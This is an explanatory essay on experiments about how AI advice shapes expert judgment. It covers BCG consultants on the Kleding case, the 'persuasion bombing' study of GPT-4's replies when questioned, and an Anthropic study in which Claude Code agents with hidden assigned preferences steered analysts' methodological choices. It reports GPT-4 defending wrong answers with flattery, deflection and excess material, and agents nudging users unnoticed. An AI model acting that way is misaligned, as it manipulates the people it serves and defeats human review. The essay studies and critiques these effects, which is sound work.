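Because the Kleding experiment assigned consultants at random, we can be fairly confident that access to GPT-4 caused the drop in right answers, but we can't tell from the percentages how it happened. One consultant may have read GPT-4's answer first and never formed a view. Another may have picked the right brand from the interviews, then changed her mind after reading GPT-4's argument. The results count both simply as wrong answers. The baseline task doesn't help distinguish them because it was about distribution channels, so there is no record of what anyone thought about the brands before seeing the AI's answer. The chat logs, which the researchers analysed in separate papers, offer some evidence of how the consultants worked and checked answers.

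Like the puzzles, the case did not test every step in forming a judgment. The chief executive had already framed the question and listed the three possible answers, so the 19-point loss came mainly from how the consultants interpreted the evidence and weighed the options. AI help with framing the question could do more damage or less.

This was one case, and the researchers picked it because GPT-4 failed at it. Based on the statistical tests, the result would probably hold for other BCG consultants working on Kleding, but the tests don't measure how often consultants meet a case like it. The working paper says it was hard to design a task where skilled people would consistently beat GPT-4. Candelon and colleagues nevertheless describe business problem solving as a capability outside the technology's frontier, which is far too broad a conclusion to draw from one case that its designers built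 to defeat the model.

In real consulting work, a manager or partner would usually read the note before it reached the client. They might catch some errors, but the coherence scores are a reason to doubt they would catch many if they hadn't studied the files.

### Stronger models

The experiment used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, which is now an old model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier. A current model might well pick the right brand, and the same experiment could then show a gain.

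Even a model that solved the Kleding case would probably get some other cases wrong, and its overall benefit would depend on how often it did. Suppose that a wrong AI answer still lowers consultants' accuracy by 19.3 percentage points, as it did here, and that a right one raises it from 84.5% to a hypothetical 95%. Access to the AI would then leave average accuracy unchanged if the AI were wrong in about 35% of cases. If it were wrong in only 5%, access would add about 9 points on average.

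So the 19-point loss can't be used to estimate how AI affects consultants' accuracy today. The finding about coherence should hold up better, because it depends partly on how readers judge a text. A stronger model will probably write at least as clearly when it is wrong, and its mistakes may be harder to spot than the one in this study, which 84.5% of consultants avoided without AI.

Consultants might not resist those mistakes as often as they resisted GPT-4's. Most had little experience with such systems in the spring of 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared. A consultant whose AI has been right about the last forty cases has less reason to spend half an hour reading the interview notes for the next one.

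## How the consultants worked with the AI and checked its answers

The chat logs offer some evidence on whether GPT-4 talked consultants out of the right brand or whether they never looked for it, which the Kleding scores can't show. Steven Randazzo of Warwick Business School and his colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original experiment, used the logs in two further papers. *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* sorts the consultants by how they divided the work with GPT-4. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* looks at how GPT-4 replied when consultants questioned its answers.

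### Three ways of dividing the work

The first paper covers 244 consultants, the same number as had GPT-4 for the Kleding case, with or without the overview of prompting. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, their own article about the research, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) count nearly 5,000 interactions, or about 20 per person. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the platform time-stamped the exchanges and that the consultants gave follow-up interviews.

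The researchers describe each group by how its members used the chat, who decided what needed to be done, and who worked out how to do it.

| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-Automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Who selected what to do | Consultant | Consultant | GPT-4 |
| Who worked out how | Largely GPT-4 | Consultant | GPT-4 |
| Typical use of GPT-4 | Back-and-forth at every stage | Questions about facts and methods, polishing their own text | All the data in one prompt |
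| Accuracy | Below Centaurs | Highest | Below Centaurs |
| Persuasiveness of the note | About equal to Centaurs | About equal to Cyborgs | Lowest |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. No consultant used the remaining combination, in which GPT-4 chooses the tasks and the consultant works out how to do them.

Cyborgs gave GPT-4 a persona, broke the case into modules, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its own work. Centaurs asked it for less. In *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes one who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then applied the formula in Excel. Self-Automators had GPT-4 do the whole task in one or two interactions. Of these, 44% accepted its output unchanged, and the rest made superficial edits. So about one in eight of all the consultants with GPT-4 submitted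 its text unchanged, in an experiment that counted towards their bonuses.

### Who interpreted the evidence

Kleding's chief executive had already framed the main question, so "what needed to be done" referred to smaller choices, such as whether to compare the brands' growth or look for complaints in the interviews. Cyborgs and Centaurs both made those choices themselves, but they differed in who then interpreted the evidence.

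The invented Kleding figures from earlier show why a request for a formula leaves so much to the person asking. The compound annual growth rate is

growth rate = (last revenue / first revenue)^(1 / number of years) − 1

The Kids brand grew from 40 to 55 million euros in three years, or 11.2% a year. A consultant who calculates growth in Excel herself has to decide which numbers to enter. If she has read about the school-uniform contract, she can subtract its 14 million euros and get 0.8% a year, slightly below the Woman brand's 1.0%. A colleague who asks GPT-4 which brand is growing fastest leaves that decision to GPT-4 along with the arithmetic, perhaps without noticing that there was a decision to make.

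Tom, who changed one figure in the AI's report on the furniture retailer, worked like a Self-Automator. Ines would have been a Centaur if she had asked an AI how to calculate a growth rate and done everything else as before.

It is hardest to tell how much of the judgment was the consultant's own in the case of Cyborgs. Suppose a consultant splits the Kleding case into six prompts and reads the six answers. She chose the order of the work and may have spent half an hour on it, but GPT-4 could still have done all the interpreting. Another consultant might send the same six prompts to test a view she already holds. Both would look highly engaged in the chat log, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of how much each consultant contributed to the judgment.

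### Where the wrong answers came from

Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Neither Walsh nor the article by Candelon and Kellogg's team gives the percentages, but the totals from the original experiment limit what they could be.

Of the 244 consultants with GPT-4, 159 chose the right brand and 85 the wrong one. At the error rate of consultants without AI, about 38 would have been wrong, so access to GPT-4 accounts for roughly 47 extra wrong answers. About 66 of the 244 were Self-Automators. If 57 of them chose the wrong brand, that group would account for all the extra wrong answers, because everyone else would have done about as well as consultants without AI. This is plausible because the researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

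The totals could also mean that Cyborgs and Self-Automators were equally accurate. In that case, both groups were right between 60% and 65% of the time, compared with 84.5% for people without AI. The Cyborgs' probing and pushing back would then not have made them more accurate than colleagues who pasted in the data and accepted the answer.

If the Self-Automators made nearly all the extra errors, a firm could concentrate on getting people to engage with the case, but if the Cyborgs made their share, engagement through the chat is not enough. Candelon and colleagues write in the 2026 article that Cyborgs "sometimes" accepted GPT-4's confident defence of a wrong answer, even after asking it to validate its work. This suggests that the Cyborgs did make their share of the errors, but "sometimes" doesn't show how many of them accepted a wrong answer this way.

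The Centaurs' lead also comes from only about 34 people. If 80% of them chose the right brand, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. It isn't clear that Centaurs did better than consultants who had no AI.

Centaurs were right more often than Cyborgs, but the two groups' notes were about equally persuasive, so a client who judged the notes by how convincing they were would have missed the difference in accuracy. The Self-Automators' notes were less persuasive than either group's, which is slightly surprising given how well graders rated the writing in GPT-4-assisted notes overall. Perhaps GPT-4's first drafts were better than most unaided notes and improved further when somebody worked on them.

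### What they learned

The researchers also say that Centaurs deepened their knowledge of business analysis ("upskilled"), while Cyborgs kept the knowledge they had and learned how to get more out of an AI ("newskilled"). They say that Self-Automators gained neither kind of skill.

These claims seem plausible, but they are hard to support with one task limited to an hour. Chat logs and interviews can show what people practised and what they believe they learned, but it would take a second test some time later to show whether a Centaur would solve the next case better without AI. The warning that firms may be "hollowing out" their expertise is even harder to support, since it concerns years of work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* provides better evidence that something like this can happen, though it studied students doing mathematics.

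### Consultants chose their own style

The researchers randomly assigned access to GPT-4, but the consultants settled into the Centaur or Cyborg style on their own. The differences in accuracy may therefore reflect which consultants adopted each style rather than the effect of the style.

Whether consultants solved the case could even have determined how they used GPT-4. Suppose a consultant reads the interviews first and sees within ten minutes that the growth in Kids is an illusion. She needs little from GPT-4 beyond a formula and some help with the wording, so the researchers would class her as a Centaur. Her colleague can't make sense of the case, keeps going back to GPT-4, and is classed as a Cyborg. Centaurs would then be more accurate because people who had solved the case needed less help, and telling the colleague to use GPT-4 less wouldn't give her the answer.

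Another problem is that the Self-Automators were defined partly by accepting GPT-4's output with few or no changes. Someone who pasted in all the data, noticed that the answer was wrong and reworked it would not have counted as one. The definition therefore excludes many of the people who caught the error, which lowers the group's accuracy however well starting with a single prompt works.

Candelon and colleagues write in their 2026 article that the consultants were not given different instructions about how to work with AI. This seems to conflict with the original experiment, in which 125 of the 244 consultants were given a half-hour overview of prompting and the other 119 were not. Because the overview was assigned at random, comparing the mix of styles in the two groups could show whether it changed how consultants worked with AI. If it produced more Self-Automators, for example, that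 would help explain why the consultants who received it finished sooner and were right less often.

A direct test would assign consultants to different ways of working with GPT-4. One group could ask it only for facts, methods and edits, another could use it for everything, and a third could be told to hand the case over to it. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard advises requiring Centaur behaviour where errors would have serious consequences. That advice is reasonable to follow until someone runs such a test, but the existing experiment hasn't shown that it would work.

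*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It also sorts people who worked with AI into three groups, and in that study the Cyborgs performed best. It measures error with a version of the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. In the simplest version, multiplied by 100, an 80% forecast for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² × 100 = 4.

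| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Cyborgs using AI | 3.8 |
| AI alone | 5.5 |
| Automators using AI | 10.4 |

The Automators, who left most of the work to the AI, were more accurate than people who worked without AI but much less accurate than the AI alone.

Only nine participants were Cyborgs, and they differed from the others in more than their forecasts. For instance, they scored higher on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. The study concludes that such traits strongly affect who works as a Cyborg. If the same is true of consultants, a firm may not get the best group's results by ordering everyone to adopt that group's habits.

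The two studies need not conflict, even if they mean the same thing by "Cyborg", because working closely with an AI should look better on a task where the AI is usually right. In one study the AI models were good forecasters, whereas the other used the Kleding case because GPT-4 failed at it.

### What GPT-4 replied when questioned

The second paper is about Cyborgs' habit of asking GPT-4 to check itself. The fullest account for general readers is Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Validation here means trying to test GPT-4's answer within the conversation by asking for clarification or justification, pointing out an inconsistency or pushing back against the conclusion. Checking the spreadsheet would also test the answer, but it would not appear in the chat.

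Reports of the study's size differ. Walsh gives 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, gives 244 consultants. Consultants with GPT-4 spent about half an hour on the case on average, so if the 72 had written all the prompts, each would have sent 60, or one every 30 seconds. More likely, all 244 wrote them, about 18 each, and 72 of them tried to validate an answer at some point.

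If so, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the chat. Some of them may have checked its claims against the files, and some had asked it for so little that there was nothing to challenge. But for a firm worried about wrong advice, the consultants who didn't challenge it could matter more than GPT-4's replies to those who did.

Walsh describes a three-stage escalation that the researchers call "persuasion bombing". When consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it produced more supporting statistics and information. If they pressed further, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After more questioning, the replies combined claims to credibility, restated arguments and attempts at rapport.

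They sort the tactics with Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

- **Trust (ethos).** GPT-4 apologised for errors while treating them as minor, displayed its calculations, or shifted responsibility to the user.
- **Logic (logos).** It added comparisons and precise-looking figures, and reframed the analysis so that it still supported the original recommendation.
- **Emotion (pathos).** It echoed the consultant's language, agreed with her points and wrote of what "we" could achieve.

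In one exchange, a consultant questioned the analysis, and GPT-4 apologized for the confusion and said the consultant did not seem to have provided any financial data. The researchers count this as deflecting responsibility, which is fair if the data were in the prompt. But the reply was true and useful if the consultant had forgotten to paste in the spreadsheet, and its wording alone doesn't show which happened.

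An invented exchange about the uniform contract shows how the appeals could work together. GPT-4 has recommended Kids, and the consultant objects that a quarter of the brand's revenue will disappear next spring. The reply begins with thanks for her sharp observation and an acknowledgement that the contract is a risk. It includes a table of growth rates, a forecast for the children's clothing market and a plan for finding new school customers, and ends by recommending Kids as still the best investment. Every sentence may be defensible, but the table still uses revenue of 55 million for Kids, including the 14 million that the consultant said won't last.

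After objecting, the consultant can therefore check whether the AI has changed the number or assumption she objected to. If it accepts her point, redoes the calculation and still recommends Kids, she has learned that the correction doesn't change its recommendation. If it accepts her point but only adds new material, it hasn't answered her objection, however long the reply is.

The added material also gives her more to check. She began with one claim and now also has a market forecast and a sales plan she didn't ask for. *Validating LLM Output?*, MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of an article the researchers published there, warns that unrequested data and analyses "could overwhelm" users and convince them to override their own expert judgment.

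### Did the rhetoric change anyone's mind?

The AI's rhetoric could have changed consultants' minds, but the chat logs can't show that it did. The researchers would need to know which brand a consultant favoured before and after the exchange, and what she would have done after a plainer reply. The logs show her preferences only when she happened to type them, and no group received plain replies for comparison.

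Three consultants could each ask GPT-4 whether it is sure about Kids, get the same long defence, and recommend Kids for different reasons. The first might already believe in Kids and ask as a formality. The second might have no opinion and be running out of time. The third might favour Woman and give up her view. GPT-4's replies would look equally persuasive in all three chats, but they would have changed one mind at most, and a single good argument might have persuaded the third consultant rather than the reply's tone or length.

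Walsh gives no count of consultants who switched. The article quotes Randazzo saying that the human "is persuaded — or just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. A persuaded consultant now believes the wrong answer and will defend it to the client, while a worn-down one may still have doubts and might voice them if a manager asked.

The escalation is also hard to interpret because consultants who were convinced by the first reply had no reason to ask again. The long exchanges therefore came disproportionately from people GPT-4 had not yet convinced, and the most intense rhetoric appears in chats where earlier rhetoric had failed. Its intensity doesn't show whether it eventually persuaded them.

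Experiments that measured persuasion directly provide better evidence that such replies can persuade. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. Their advantage appeared to come from the amount of information they could produce quickly, since human experts could, after coaching, match an AI restricted to human speed and message length. This supports the worry about volume. However, the AI's job in these experiments was to persuade, and the people it tried to persuade were not consultants working with a spreadsheet open.

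GPT-4 quite likely persuaded some BCG consultants to choose the wrong brand, and Candelon and Kellogg's team say that it did. These accounts don't show how many consultants it persuaded or which part of its replies persuaded them.

### Why GPT-4 kept its answer

Hila Lifshitz of Warwick Business School, a co-author of both papers, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". The researchers could see what the system wrote in the chat logs, but they did not examine the training that led it to respond that way.

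Some of the cases have a more ordinary explanation. Many of the consultants asked for further justification, which is a request for arguments in favour of the recommendation. A junior colleague given the same instruction would also come back with more reasons for Kids. Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, similarly argues in a short critical note that the model responds the way people do when told to validate their answer. This doesn't explain the replies that conceded an error and kept the conclusion built on it, but it does suggest asking a different question, such as "What would have to be true for Woman to be the better choice?" instead of "Can you justify Kids?"

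The wording may well matter, since BCG gave prompting GPT-4 to think more carefully as one of two ways to solve the case. If that worked even occasionally, GPT-4's replies did not support its first answer in every conversation, and some ways of questioning it were worth the effort.

Downes also doubts that the case had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4's defense of its answer was legitimate, and "persuasion bombing" would be an unfair name for it. This doubt is reasonable for business cases in general, but it is weaker here because 84.5% of consultants working without AI agreed with the designers' intended answer. His complaint that the model dates from 2023 is stronger. Later models may give way more readily when challenged, which would create the opposite risk that a consultant's mistaken objection leads the AI to abandon a correct answer.

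### What this means for human review

The study covers only one kind of review, in which the person who asked for an answer questions the same AI about it in the same conversation. It doesn't cover a manager who reads the note alongside the interviews, or a colleague who solves the case separately. The study is therefore too narrow to support Lifshitz's claim to Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised."

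The narrower conclusion matters whether or not anyone was persuaded. A check is useful only if it tends to come out differently when the answer is wrong. If GPT-4 defends right and wrong recommendations with equal confidence, a consultant can't tell from its defence which kind she has, even if she is immune to flattery. Shaw and Nave's participants had a related problem, since they felt equally sure of right and wrong advice.

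The researchers' recommendations rely more on people than Lifshitz's remark suggests. They want firms to train staff to recognise the tactics and to check facts outside the chat. In the invented case, that means opening the spreadsheet and subtracting 14 from 55, because the AI's replies can't affect the result. The Centaur with her Excel formula was already working this way, which may be part of why her group did best.

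They also suggest asking for neutral, academic answers instead of confident ones. This might remove the compliments, but the recommendation could still be wrong, and some readers may trust it more in a neutral tone. Their other proposal is a "judge agent", a separate AI system that criticises the first one's output. Using a judge has an advantage over asking the first system a follow-up question, because nobody has asked the judge to defend anything. But if it runs on the same model and is given the same files, it may well misread the uniform contract in the same way. Its value would depend on how often it catches the first system's errors, which a firm could measure on old cases with known answers.

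### What people say about their own practice

In follow-up interviews, Centaurs' answers suggested that they limited GPT-4's role partly to avoid relying on it too much, Walsh reports. They were also wary of changing established ways of working, and some felt uneasy about taking credit for text that an AI had written, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. These reasons have little to do with GPT-4's weakness on the Kleding case. The Centaurs may have protected themselves from its error there largely out of habit and misgivings about using AI. The same caution would have hurt their results on the shoe-launch tasks, where consultants did better the more of GPT-4's text they kept.

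Lifshitz believes that handing work over to AI is more common outside the experiment. She says that in many organisations people copy information into an AI, edit the result slightly and paste it into their work, whereas the BCG consultants were diligent and knew that researchers were watching. This is her impression, not a count, and there are also reasons to expect the opposite, since a consultant on a real project has weeks instead of an hour, knows the client, and will have to answer questions about the recommendation in person.

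If people do commonly start from an AI's draft, most of their effort shifts from writing to reviewing. A reviewer who starts with a finished draft is in Tom's position, and to find what is missing she has to go back to the files and do some of the work the draft was supposed to save. Managers may still find human review reassuring, like the pharmaceutical executives Randazzo described to Walsh, who saw little to worry about because they had humans in the loop.

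Her manager probably can't tell from the note whether she did. *GPT in the Loop*, by Yang, Allen and colleagues, reports an experiment at a leading consulting firm in which managers could not identify content written with GPT's help when nobody told them its source. Counting how often staff accept the AI's output won't help much either. Candelon and colleagues point out in their 2026 article that a Self-Automator who accepts a first draft and a Cyborg who accepts a tenth may look identical in such figures.

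The article therefore advises companies to track the quality of the interaction throughout the work. Chat logs would be a better measure than acceptance rates, but they leave out everything consultants do outside the chat. For example, a consultant might study the interviews for twenty minutes, choose Woman, and then paste the files into one prompt to see whether GPT-4 agreed. The log would look almost the same as that of a consultant who had read nothing.

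## Analysts whose AI agent favoured one method

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment with professional data analysts. The researchers varied the AI's recommendation at random to see whether the analysts' choices varied with it. This method can show how a recommendation affects the choices of a group, which chat logs can't show because they don't record what a consultant would have chosen if the AI had recommended something else.

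Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a study of whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions or defer to the agent. Amaç Herdağdelen, who was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, ran it with Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, who worked for Anthropic. They tested the company's own programming assistant, Claude Code. The findings are poor publicity for the product, but the post comes from the company's alignment team, which looks for problems of this sort, so the researchers had reasons both to find a problem and not to find one.

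### The farm programme

Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that 61 analysts with experience in causal inference (methods for working out whether one thing caused another) were asked whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end its advisory programme for farms. Fifty used Claude Code, which can write and run the code for an analysis, and 11 chose to work without it. The 50 used the model Claude Opus 4.8 and spent about an hour on the task, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the study.

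Before making a recommendation, each analyst had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to cover and how much weight to give each one. For each of these four choices, the researchers flipped a coin for every analyst to decide which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. A fifth flip decided whether the agent would favour expanding the programme or ending it.

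The agent had hidden instructions on which side to take. It had to argue honestly, without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none of them suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's views.

### Harvest per hectare or per euro

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options for each choice. For productivity, they were crop yield per hectare and crop yield per unit of operating cost. These invented figures show how both could be defensible and still lead to different advice:

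| | Without the programme | With the programme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest per hectare | 5.0 tonnes | 5.5 tonnes | +10% |
| Operating cost per hectare | €1,000 | €1,080 | +8% |
| Harvest per €1,000 spent | 5.0 tonnes | 5.1 tonnes | +2% |

The cooperative in the experiment had a threshold for a worthwhile productivity gain. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives it as 3 to 4%. In the invented example, the programme's gain is well above that threshold when measured per hectare but below it when measured per euro.

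Both calculations are correct. Harvest per hectare is the better measure if the farmers can't get more land, and harvest per euro is better if they have spare land but little cash. The harvest data can't show which measure matters more to the cooperative.

A reviewer looking for mistakes would therefore find none in either analysis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used AI agents to study how prior beliefs can bias data analysis, and many of the agents' final reports passed a methodological review. A reviewer who sees only the final report may not learn which other analyses were possible, or what they would have shown.

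### How many choices followed the agent

The analysts' choices matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, report Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* If the agent had no influence, the expected figure would be 50%, so some of the matches must be luck. Suppose that a share *f* of the choices simply follow the agent and the rest split evenly between the two options. Then

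f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.86, so f = 0.72

Out of 100 choices, about 72 follow the agent, 14 match it by luck and 14 go the other way.

| Choice | Options | Matched the agent | Implied share following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% | 84% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or weight farms by production | 90% | 80% |
| Comparison method | Compare changes over time, or compare levels after adjusting for differences between farms | 82% | 64% |
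| Farms covered | All members, or enrolled farms only | 81% | 62% |

The matching figures for each choice come from OBOZ.UA, and the last column is calculated from them using the formula. The analysts knew statistical methods but were new to farming, which might explain why they followed the agent more on how to measure a farm's productivity than on how to compare farms. But with only 50 analysts, differences of 10 points between choices could easily be due to chance.

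Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate a large overall effect of 72 percentage points (p < .001). According to KIberblick, they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This would be a greater concern if the effect were smaller.

The 72% figure is specific to this experiment, which used a single task with synthetic data. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also made the agent's preferences stronger than usual to measure how they influenced the analysts. The figure might be much lower with an agent that sets out both options evenly, or with an analyst who knows the client well.

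### Measuring influence without a right answer

The puzzle and Kleding experiments measured the harm from AI advice by counting wrong answers. The farm experiment did not require a known correct answer, because the researchers could compare analysts whose agents favoured different options.

Suppose that 70% of analysts would choose yield per hectare on their own. Because a coin flip decides which option each agent favours, about 70% of both groups would choose yield per hectare if the agents had no influence. Analysts' choices would then match their agent's about 70% of the time in the group whose agent favoured that measure and about 30% of the time in the other, which averages about 50%.

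If 72% of choices follow the agent and the other 28% still divide 70 to 30, yield per hectare would get about 92% of the choices when the agent favoured it and about 20% when the agent favoured the other measure. The difference is 72 points, the same as the share of choices that follow the agent, so the earlier assumption of an even split simplifies the calculation without changing the answer. The calculation also assumes that nobody deliberately chose against the agent's recommendation. If a few people did, slightly more than 72% followed it.

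Random assignment also gets around the problem Tejeda and colleagues raised, that a person who agrees with an AI might have made the same choice anyway. It lets researchers estimate how often that happened across the whole group, even if nobody recorded a first view, but it can't identify the individuals. If one analyst's agent favoured yield per hectare and she chose it, she might be among the 72% or among the 14% who matched by luck.

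### When the analyst already had a view

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them. The 6% roughly indicates how often people change their minds for other reasons, such as a surprise in the data. The agent's disagreement therefore accounts for about 54 of the 60 percentage points, close to the researchers' own estimate of 53.

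The 60% switching rate probably comes from only a couple of dozen cases. KIberblick reports that on 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Fifty analysts each made four choices about method, so the analyst went first on at most about 46 of the 200. The agent would have disagreed on around half of those. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

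A stated preference may also have been tentative. An analyst who types "I was thinking of yield per hectare" may have considered the matter for ten seconds, and could sensibly switch after hearing a good reason. Still, the result suggests that having a view beforehand does little to keep analysts from switching when the agent argues well for the alternative.

On most decisions, the analysts had not stated a view, and the researchers think many had not yet formed one when the agent gave its own. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might prefer the other option. It influenced the analysts without deceiving them, by "making the case for only one option".

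Other experiments also suggest that people can adopt an AI's answer when they have none of their own. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, describes research by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. They gave that answer much less often when they saw an AI's suggestion, which was deliberately wrong.

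### The recommendation to the cooperative

The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expanding it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it.

With 50 analysts, the only plausible numbers that give those percentages are 15 out of 28 and 8 out of 22. The gap between them is 17 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

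1.96 × √(0.536 × 0.464 / 28 + 0.364 × 0.636 / 22) = 0.27

or 27 points. The interval therefore runs from 10 points against the agent's preference to about 45 points in its favour. The agent may have had no direct effect on the recommendation, or it may have had a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 17 points, the researchers would have needed about 127 analysts in each group.

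The researchers' own test gave a similar result. TecnoAndroid reports that it also took into account a third possible recommendation, to prolong the programme. The p-value was 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main model, which adjusts for some characteristics of the participants. Both p-values are one-tailed, meaning they test for an effect in one direction only. Two-tailed tests would give roughly 0.07 and 0.14. The researchers faced much the same problem as their participants, since both analyses are defensible but only the unadjusted one gives a one-tailed p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold.

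By this stage, the analysts had an estimate of the programme's effect and a threshold to compare it with, so the agent had less left to influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's preference still made analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

The agent's earlier preferences probably affected the result more. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips about method predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. These percentages are consistent with 31 and 23 correct predictions out of 38. A prediction rule fitted to so few cases can be less accurate on new ones, but the result makes sense. In the invented example, an analyst who applies the threshold conscientiously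 will recommend expanding the programme if she measures yield per hectare and ending it if she measures yield per euro.

### Where the reasons came from

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Several press accounts say that 15% of the analysts credited the agent with the arguments, but 15% is the share who mentioned the agent. An analyst who wrote "I had Claude run the comparison" would have mentioned it without crediting it with an argument, so the share who credited it could be lower.

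The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything. Someone asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally talk about land, and may not think to say where she heard the argument. Some analysts may also have known the arguments already, since the case for comparing changes over time, for example, is in many textbooks. But prior knowledge doesn't explain the nearly identical wording as easily.

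The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately and could give sensible reasons for them. But a manager reading their answers would usually not have known that the reasons came from the agent, or that the agent would have given equally sensible reasons for the opposite choice.

### Whose recommendation was it?

Of the analysts who answered the closing questionnaire, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced those who gave it the leading role. Analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

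The 52% were not necessarily mistaken, because the question was about the recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was smallest and might have been zero. An analyst could say, "I recommended expansion because the gain was above the threshold, and I would have said so whatever the agent thought," and be right about that last step, even if the agent had chosen the measure that put the gain above the threshold.

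Asking people whether a decision feels like theirs is therefore a poor way to find out how much an AI influenced it. It would be more useful to ask about individual steps, such as who first suggested yield per hectare and whether anyone considered the alternative.

### When a borrowed argument becomes your own

TecnoAndroid fairly objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. The analysts learned their statistical methods from other people, and using those methods does not make an analysis less their own.

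If the coin had landed the other way, the same analysts would usually have accepted the opposite conclusion. This suggests that the agent's preference, rather than anything about the cooperative, determined their conclusions.

Even that need not be a failure of judgment. If two options are equally good, following an agent's suggestion is as good a way to choose as any. But yield per hectare and yield per euro aren't interchangeable for the cooperative if one leads to expanding the programme and the other to ending it. An analyst who has heard only the argument for yield per hectare may not think to ask which measure the cooperative cares about, or to report both results.

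Suppose the agent tells two analysts to measure yield per hectare because land is scarce. The first asks the cooperative whether this is true and keeps the argument after learning that its members have planted every field they own. The second keeps it because it sounds right. Both reports will give the same reason, but only the first analyst has grounds to believe it applies to these farms. If the cooperative had told her that a fifth of the land was unused because its members couldn't afford seed, she would have changed her measure, while the second analyst would still have used yield per hectare.

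So an argument from any source can become someone's own judgment, provided they have considered the alternative and know what would change their mind. Turner, who writes about data analysis, has a similar standard for putting his name to an analysis. He wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. He suggests giving a coding agent standing instructions to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

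When analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives (39% of decisions), their decisions mostly seem unlikely to meet this standard. Some of those analysts may have known both options well and seen no need to discuss them, and the chat wouldn't show that. The other decisions are harder to judge, because an analyst who asked the agent for alternatives may have weighed them carefully or just skimmed the reply.

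### Faster work and fewer serious errors

The 50 analysts with Claude Code took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for the 11 who worked without an agent. Three of the 50 (6%) made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 (55%).

A difference in errors this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the agent may not have caused it. The coin flips determined only which options the agent favoured. The 11 analysts without an agent had chosen to work that way, and Mediafax reports that they had less experience on average. Less experienced analysts would probably take longer and make more serious errors even if everyone used the same tools. To measure the agent's benefit, the researchers would have had to randomly assign who used it.

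The agent quite plausibly did help. It could prevent an analyst from making a coding mistake and, in the same hour, determine whether she measured yield per hectare or per euro. A firm that looked only at speed and errors would see the benefit but miss the agent's influence on her choice of measure, because neither choice counts as an error.

### Preferences that nobody assigned

In ordinary use, nobody randomly assigns different preferences to different people's agents. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The Insider's Russian-language report *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes the researchers' concern that AI preferences nobody chose could influence important policy decisions and research.

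One consequence is that separate teams may agree more often than their independence would suggest. Suppose that two analysts would each split evenly between the options on their own. They would agree on all four choices about method once in 16 times. If both use an agent with the same preferences, and each matches it 86% of the time, they agree on any one choice with a probability of

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76

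and on all four about one time in three (0.76⁴ = 0.33). This assumes that the four choices are independent and that an agent's usual preferences influence people as much as the deliberately strengthened ones in the experiment, so the true figure may well be lower.

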